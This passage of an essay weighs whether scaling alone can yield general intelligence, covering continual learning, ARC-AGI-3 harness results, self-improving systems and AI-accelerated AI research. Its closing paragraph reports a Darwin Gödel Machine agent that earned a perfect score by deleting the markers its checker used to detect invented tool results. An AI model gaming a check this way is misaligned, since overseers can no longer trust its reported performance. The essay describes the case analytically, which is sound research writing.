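Here *h* is the unit's output, the *w<sub>k</sub>* are its outgoing weights, and η is a number slightly below 1. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.01 contributes 0.04, so the algorithm would replace it first. At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit every ten steps in a layer of 1,000. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first. The algorithm also protects it from replacement for a while, because its contribution starts at zero.

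This kept the network learning throughout the sequence. Penalising large weights and adding a little random noise also helped a lot. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) traces the loss of plasticity to the nonlinear units that give deep networks their power, because deep networks made only of linear units don't have this problem.

A supporter of scaling can reply that these networks were small and that language models usually learn from thoroughly mixed data rather than from one narrow task after another. This is a fair reply for pretraining, but less so for a system that has to keep learning while in use. It would be stronger if someone showed that large networks keep their plasticity over years of changing tasks without special treatment. Continual backpropagation is also a general method that adds a little random search to gradient descent, so even if it proves necessary,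 it would do little to undermine the bitter lesson.

Sutton goes further in the Sequoia Capital podcast and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't show this, because they scored the network on each picture task only while it was learning that task.

### A world too big to learn once

The *big world hypothesis*, which Sutton and Khurram Javed set out in 2024, is that the world is too complex for any agent to learn once and for all. An agent can't store the best policy for every situation, even with unlimited data, so it should use its limited capacity for its current situation and adjust as the situation changes. More computing power wouldn't remove the problem, because the world contains other agents whose computers are improving too.

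Suppose an agent can remember only one number and must predict the daily temperature in a place that alternates between 100 days at 0 degrees and 100 days at 20. The best fixed prediction is 10, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. An agent that replaces its number each day with the previous day's temperature is wrong by 20 degrees once every 100 days, an average error of 0.2. An agent with enough memory to store a calendar of the changes could do even better without learning anything new. The strength of the hypothesis therefore depends on how much of the real world follows patterns that an agent could store in advance.

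Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will need to do some learning during use when an accurate world model can't be learned in advance, and that its interaction with the world will limit how fast it learns.

Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. The agent repeatedly goes through five steps:

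1. It constructs new features, which are patterns in its experience.
2. It turns a promising feature into a subtask, such as making the feature occur.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what following that option leads to.
5. It plans with these models, and the results show which features deserve to be kept.

Under OaK, a robot that notices doors could learn to reach them and later plan a trip room by room instead of one movement at a time. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which also adapts. The agent invents its own subtasks, but the reward stays fixed, so OaK is an attempt to make search and optimisation against a fixed objective work. It adds ways of learning, but no built-in facts about the world. OaK is still largely a plan, and it needs deep networks that can learn continually without breaking down.

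Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. They also reject synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake".

### Learning within the prompt

Supporters of scaling can best answer Sutton by arguing that language models already learn during use, without changing their weights. GPT-3 picked up new tasks from examples in its prompt, though its designers had built no mechanism for this. A language model could handle the temperature problem by reading yesterday's temperature. The software around a model (its *harness*) can also save notes and return them to the prompt later.

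Keeping a model's experience in its prompt works surprisingly well but has limits. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token prompt in 20 days. After that, it has to discard or summarise its experience, and the summary may omit something that later matters. Notes are also a weak substitute for practice, since writing down how to play the violin doesn't make someone able to play it. Developers can train the next version on the last one's experience, but that is a slow form of continual learning that people run from outside the model.

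If a model with fixed weights improved at an unfamiliar job for a year, as a good new employee does, that would be strong evidence that prompts and notes are enough. The evidence would be weaker if people had designed the model's harness for that job.

### Starting knowledge and few examples

Children also learn much of what they know from very few examples. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, made this central to his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He measures how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For each task, in simplified form, the system earns

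$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game of difficulty 10, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. If intelligence is difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, the program that needs 4 units of experience scores 2, while the one that needs 99 scores 0.1. On this definition, more training data can raise a system's skill while lowering its intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure instead counts the reward an agent obtains, without subtracting what its designers put into it.

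A supporter of scaling may care more about skill. Pretraining data can also be divided among all the tasks it prepares a model for. If 10 trillion tokens prepare a model for a million tasks, that is 10 million tokens per task, and each new task may then need only a few examples in the prompt.

In Chollet's first ARC test, the solver had to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Pretrained language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had been trained partly on ARC's public examples, scored 76%, and 88% with roughly 170 times as much computing. The prediction that larger base models would fail therefore held up much better than the prediction that systems built on language models would fail. Chollet's organisation has since begun testing systems on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

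In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues suggested knowledge that people might start with, including an intuitive physics, in which objects persist and don't pass through each other, and an intuitive psychology, in which other people have goals. They also wanted machines to build causal models, combine known parts into new wholes, and use earlier learning to learn faster. In their example, DeepMind's program trained on the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still played far worse than a person with two hours of practice.

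That gap has narrowed considerably. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, based on MuZero, slightly exceeded human testers in the median of 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. It had no built-in physics or psychology. One of its main improvements over MuZero was an extra objective that made its predicted internal states match the states it later computed from the screen, which is close to LeCun's idea. So a learned world model with a well-chosen objective supplied some of what Lake and colleagues thought might have to be built in.

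People still need far less practice than machines to learn to drive. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a learner in Florida needs with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, plus billions in simulation. The learner also brings about 16 years of seeing and moving, and whatever evolution provided. Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning things "relevant in the human world". The results on AIXI and no free lunch showed that some bias is unavoidable in theory. It is an empirical question how much of that bias people must design and how much a system can learn from data, and recent results mostly suggest that more of it can be learned.

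### Adding symbols

Another proposal, called *neurosymbolic AI*, is to combine neural networks with explicit rules and concepts. A program that applies the rule for addition adds 20-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, while GPT-3 became less accurate as the numbers got longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for over a decade that networks that learn statistical patterns need symbolic methods to be reliable.

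Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. Cao thinks that people invent ideas by revising a graph of concepts, and that a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored. As a demonstration, his company says its system designed a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades, so the example is little evidence of whether the system needed its symbolic part.

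Older claims that networks can't combine familiar parts in new ways have also weakened. In 2018, Lake and Marco Baroni showed that standard networks failed badly at following new combinations of known commands. In 2023, they trained an ordinary network on a long series of small tasks that required such combinations, and it matched people on a similar test. They changed the training but added no symbolic machinery to the network.

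In mathematics, though, developers have in a sense already added symbolic parts. The proof checkers that mathematicians ran on Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis apply exact logical rules, and language models routinely run programs to do arithmetic. These parts sit outside the network, as tools or sources of reward, so whether they count as additions depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

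### The age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has unusual authority when he doubts scaling because he did so much to make it the industry's strategy. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is the most fundamental problem. He thinks pretraining misled people into picturing general intelligence as a finished system that already knows everything, when a person lacks most of that knowledge and relies on continual learning. He pictures superintelligence as closer to an extremely able 15-year-old who still has to learn each job.

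Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that research is now the bottleneck again. According to the Israeli news site CTech, he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His company still seeks large-scale computing, however, and gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform in July 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By August it had raised $7 billion and was possibly close to showing its first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Sutskever has not published the principle he thinks would make models generalise better, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it would be an addition or a better learner.

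Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less committed than the other three. He thinks existing techniques might reach general intelligence with "some innovation", but puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In interviews he has named continual learning, memory and long-term planning as weaknesses of current systems. DeepMind is accordingly both scaling its language models and building world models.

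## A test on unfamiliar games

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that draw on continual learning, memory and planning, the weaknesses that Hassabis named. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out how each game works and how to win. The best score on games hidden from developers rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in about six months. Some of the rise came from better models and some from changes to the harnesses around them, so the results help show how much of a system's competence lies in the trained model.

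### Games without instructions

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. This is close to the starting knowledge that Lake and colleagues wanted to build into machines.

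The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, infer rules from sparse feedback, test hypotheses, recover from wrong assumptions, and carry lessons from one level to the next. ARC Prize counts the last of these as continual learning.

The designers also tried to make each game new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished. So when ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every one.

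The test has 25 public games, which anyone can practise on, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for an annual contest. The public games are easier, and a high score on them proves little. ARC Prize itself released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### How the scoring works

If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

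$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

To set *h*, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game and takes the one in the middle, such as the third of five. A cap stops an unusually fast solution from counting for much more than 100%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, an agent might do this:

| Level | Weight | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
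|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 4.03/15, or 27%, even though it completed four of the five levels. An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. A model that scores 0.51% therefore rarely completed even the first level without wasting moves.

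Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can spend any amount of time thinking or searching between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, not how much computation it uses.

### Two memory settings

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the semi-private games, a surprisingly low score for a model that could solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

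The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. That is enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, if each cell takes one character. A model that needed more moves than that began to lose its earliest observations.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure.

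OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the harness was at fault, but the pattern also appeared when ARC Prize tested a later model on games developers could not see. ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its *standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's own memory features, which can preserve and compact earlier reasoning.

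ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these semi-private scores from September, with the cost of each run in US dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

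Raising effort from medium to the highest setting added 24 points to the score with the standard harness, but barely changed it with the adapter. One would expect this if Astra spent much of the extra thinking recovering conclusions it had already reached. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves.

### Writing the rules as a program

Other developers built much more elaborate harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, in which a model first decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with the recorded moves, and uses the program to plan.

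Suppose the model has written a program in which the right-hand key moves a blue square one cell to the right. In the game, the square moves two cells when it crosses a yellow cell, so the program's prediction is wrong. The model adds a rule for yellow cells and checks that the new program still reproduces every earlier move. It can then try thousands of sequences inside the program and play only the best one, so the search uses no actions in the game. This resembles the search in AlphaZero and MuZero, but Schema's models write the rules as a program while they play.

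Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reported both scores themselves, for the public games. When Schema scored below 80 on a game, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other unverified public scores of 99% or more from July, mostly from harnesses that also had models write and test such programs.

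ARC Prize had explained why it distrusted specialised harnesses when it launched the test. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game. ARC Prize nevertheless concludes in its technical report that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games.

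### The results of December 2026

On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its annual contest, in which entries had to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. ARC Prize had offered $700,000 for a score of 100% (*ARC-AGI-3 Competition*), but nobody claimed the money. Four teams passed 85% on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles with worked examples. The best team scored 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%.

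The commercial models' results show the same gap between harnesses as Astra's did in September. These are the main semi-private scores in order:

| When reported (2026) | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
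| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry used reinforcement learning to train a small image network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as it could to raise its chance of reaching a solution. The runner-up also relied on wide exploration.

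One of the 2026 entries relied instead on a pretrained language model, the open Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Despite its name, that leaderboard ranks entries on hidden games. The system's agents tried short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices working together.

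That is probably right about winning the contest, but many of the components Frieder lists deal with a shortage of hardware. The model had 176 billion parameters and had to run on one graphics card for nine hours, so Frieder removed parts of it, stored its numbers in three bits each and moved some of its working memory elsewhere. These measures help a capable model run on limited hardware, but they provide little evidence of what such a model lacks. The files of rules and hypotheses are more relevant, since they did for Frieder's agents what preserved reasoning did for Astra.

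### The model or the machinery?

One interpretation of these results is that memory was a missing part that people had to add. Astra had the same weights in both conditions, yet preserving its reasoning raised its high-effort score from 54.8% to 99.9%. Gemini 4 Argon's score nearly doubled with its own adapter. Pretraining and reinforcement learning had produced models that could work out a game's rules but could not make good use of them if the software kept discarding their conclusions.

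A supporter of scaling can answer that a model needed only a record of its own earlier thinking, which the adapter provides without adding rules for the games or a planning program. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, whereas Schema's designers had set up a procedure to make earlier models do this. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the standard harness takes away something they had in training.

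Other harnesses have also done well with simple records. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% over 25 games with little more than a log file that the model could consult. Its design draws on PRO-LONG, a research project which found that a searchable log roughly matched Schema's scores with about a fifth as many tokens. The harness in the winning paper of ARC Prize's contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, likewise lets a model search its complete history with code.

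Comparing models under the same harness helps decide between the two interpretations. Without preserved reasoning, the best semi-private score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September. By all descriptions the harness worked much the same way both times, so most of that gain must have come from the model. The two models also differed when their reasoning was preserved. At the same effort setting, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 98.6% on the harder semi-private ones.

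So a near-perfect score required memory, but memory alone was far from enough for Sol. With Schema, Sol got 95.35% on the public games, so an elaborate harness could make up for most of what the model lacked, at least on games that the harness's builders could study. Astra needed much less help. The technical report had predicted something like this, on the grounds that good general ideas tend to start in outside harnesses and end up inside the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later trained into OpenAI's models by the company.

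The gain between models is hard to explain, though, because developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them without seeing the hidden ones. ARC Prize suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' correct code for colours, which nobody had given it. We therefore can't tell from the score whether Astra improved because it is better at learning in general, because it had a lot of practice at this type of game, or both.

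Preserved reasoning is still an addition, even for those who claim that nothing needs adding, because somebody had to design it. But it is a very general one, closer to Tesauro's neural network than to Michie's list of noughts-and-crosses positions, and the same memory features work in ordinary chat and programming. These results are therefore a much bigger problem for the view that a designer must supply the world model than for the view that a trained network needs some lasting memory.

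### What the test leaves out

A player has to discover each game's goal but doesn't have to invent one, because a designer has already decided what counts as winning. The games also contain no language and no other people to persuade or cooperate with. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to cover the invention of goals.

The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so a partly summarised record of a whole game can fit in a prompt. The test therefore provides little evidence about Sutton's objection that an agent must keep learning for years.

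In these games too, the player can recover from mistakes by restarting a level or, in some games, taking back a move. The program also receives the exact colour of every cell and has unlimited time to respond. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program could control a robot.

Finally, the score ignores most of what Chollet's definition of intelligence puts in the denominator. It counts experience in the game, but not computation or the knowledge a system brings to the game, which for a language model includes a large part of everything people have written. Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game.

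## Systems that improve their own learning methods

People designed the memory features that helped Astra, as well as continual backpropagation and LeCun's world models. A supporter of scaling can accept that general intelligence needs a component like these but deny that people have to design it. If scaling produces a system that is good enough at AI research, that system could find the missing component and build it into its successor, in which case scaling would be enough indirectly.

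The argument requires ordinary scaling to produce systems that can do competent AI research before it stalls, and the missing part to be something those systems can find with the resources available. If both premises hold, the recipe satisfies the third reading of "enough", that nobody has to design a further part by hand, even though the finished system contains more than the recipe did. If people find the part with a machine's help, that supports only the second reading, because people still do some of the designing. The first reading is unaffected, since it concerns only what the best behaviour would be like.

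These systems have two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns or solves tasks. In the outer loop, a search changes how the agent works and keeps the changes that raise a score called the *outer objective*. Three systems show how much each loop can do.

### A learning rule found by machine

People wrote the rules by which MENACE, AlphaZero and R1-Zero learned. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a *Nature* paper with David Silver among its authors, used a machine to find such a rule:

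1. A population of agents plays many different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and some further predictions, and nobody specifies what most of these predictions should mean.
2. A second network, the meta-network, receives an agent's recent outputs and rewards and produces a target for each output.
3. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets, so the meta-network acts as the learning rule.
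4. After several such updates, the program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and changes it in the direction that increases them.

If η stands for the meta-network's weights, the outer objective is

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\eta,\mathcal{E}}\bigl[R(\theta,\mathcal{E})\bigr],$$

the average total reward *R* over environments ℰ, for agents whose weights θ came from learning with rule η.

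A rule with one adjustable number, η, shows how the outer loop works. Suppose an agent has a single weight, which starts at 0 and should be 3, and the rule adds η times a signal of 4 to it. The agent's score is minus the squared distance from 3. With η = 0.5, the weight becomes 2 and the score is −1. With η = 0.6, the weight becomes 2.4 and the score is −0.36. The outer loop therefore raises η until it reaches 0.75, where the weight reaches 3 in one step.

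Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 when averaged over the middle half of its results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This beat every existing hand-designed rule. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is better evidence that it generalises because the search had not used those benchmarks. A second search, on a more varied set of environments, produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

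The discovered predictions captured information that people had not asked for, such as whether a large reward was coming and how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions. So the search found useful new quantities as well as better settings for known ones. But it could look only for rules that work by setting targets for an agent's network. It could not add a lasting memory or a planner, and the outer loop used a conventional, human-written reinforcement learning method. According to Kahn, Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence.

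### Programs that a language model proposes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs and repeatedly has a language model modify some of the better ones. An evaluator, typically supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. The user also describes the problem and provides a starting program, often a naive solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database, and that the database uses methods such as MAP-Elites to keep some variety among its programs.

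One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. This kind of problem suits AlphaEvolve well because a program can check a proposed method exactly and count the multiplications.

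AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the language models it relies on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the whole training run by 1%, which implies that the operation took up only about 5% of the run. The saving is valuable at that scale, but it makes the existing method faster without changing what the model learns. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* comes closer to the indirect argument. It used AlphaEvolve to find new learning algorithms for games in which players can't see everything, and these outperformed the best existing ones.

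Choosing the evaluator can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often could not specify these at the start, because the details became clear only when they saw the search results. They kept the objective fixed within each run and revised it between runs in response to the results.

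### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs are almost never available for real software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small harness written in Python, and repeats these steps:

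1. It selects a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent examines records of its own failures and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

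where α is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to write several solutions and compare them. The system did worse when it kept only the latest agent, or when the agent making the edits was never allowed to improve.

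The outer objective in this case was the score on programming tasks, because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. That score is a reasonable but imperfect measure of the ability to improve oneself, since an agent can be good at fixing bugs but unable to identify a better learning method.

| System | Outer objective | Who chose it | What the system could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
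| Disco57 | Reward that agents earn in 57 Atari games | Oh and colleagues | The games, the agents' network design, the form of the rule and the outer loop |
| AlphaEvolve | The evaluator's score | The user, often after several attempts | The evaluator, the language models' weights and the evolutionary procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of programming tasks solved | Its designers | The tasks, the language model's weights, the upkeep of the archive and the choice of parents |

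Later systems move some items out of the last column. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well whole families of agents perform. If one agent scores 40% and its descendants average 42%, while another scores 35% and its descendants average 50%, the second is the more promising parent. These systems still need a score, because even an agent that can rewrite everything needs some way to tell which rewrites to keep.

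### How much AI research does AI do?

People set up the search in each of these three systems for a single project. The indirect argument also covers language models that do the everyday work of an AI company, such as writing code and planning experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

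IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

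The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgement of Claude. It also measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up directly by sending staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic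 removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why a doubling of the rate of progress would imply that AI had multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to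 nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra's estimates depend on the assumptions of this simple model.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, and estimates that the loop in which better AI speeds up work on the next AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to another 0.2 units by making AI better at research. The total is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, and the process dies out. It sustains itself only if each unit leads to at least one more. Naam adds that because progress gets harder, better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. In that case AI could contribute a lot without any visible acceleration. Naam saw no acceleration when writing in September, so METR's findings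 weaken the case, though they don't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

### Four routes, and a way to join them

A doubling of progress could come from doing more of the same, faster. The indirect argument, however, has to cover the case in which more of the same isn't enough. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, keeps these possibilities apart. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people:

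- scaling models and data
- shifts to a new technological paradigm
- better coordination among many agents
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors

Listing paradigm shifts separately from scaling leaves open whether larger versions of today's systems would be enough. The indirect argument joins these two routes by claiming that scaling will produce systems good enough at research to find the new paradigm. All four routes also start from human-level AI. If the missing part is needed to reach that level, the systems doing the research have to find it while they still lack it themselves. This is possible, since a research system with a poor memory could design a better one, much as people who can't fly designed aeroplanes.

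### From better scores to new principles

Current systems are clearly good at improving something that a program can measure. Whether they can also discover new principles of learning depends partly on what counts as a new principle. Disco57's predictions were new to its designers, and AlphaEvolve's learning algorithms for games were also new. But neither result is a new way of learning on the scale of, say, training deep networks by gradient descent.

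Some missing parts would be easy to search for once somebody had a test for them. A team that wanted models to learn new games from fewer moves could generate thousands of games and score each candidate method overnight. Learning continually for years is much harder to test. If each trial takes a year and a company can run 100 at once, trying 1,000 methods takes ten years. The company would need a quicker test, but that test could select the wrong method, because a method that copes well with a week of new experience may fail after a year.

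Human researchers rarely have a reliable score for an idea either, so they use judgement to decide which experiment to run next. Models seem to be acquiring some of this judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The rise is encouraging for the indirect argument, although choosing the next step within a project is a smaller decision than abandoning the project for a different approach. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes a similar limitation in METR's evidence, much of which comes from tasks with clear answers.

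### The same difficulties one level up

An outer search also optimises an objective, so it can fail in familiar ways, such as by exploiting flaws in its evaluator. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents on whether they avoided inventing the results of their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect invented results.

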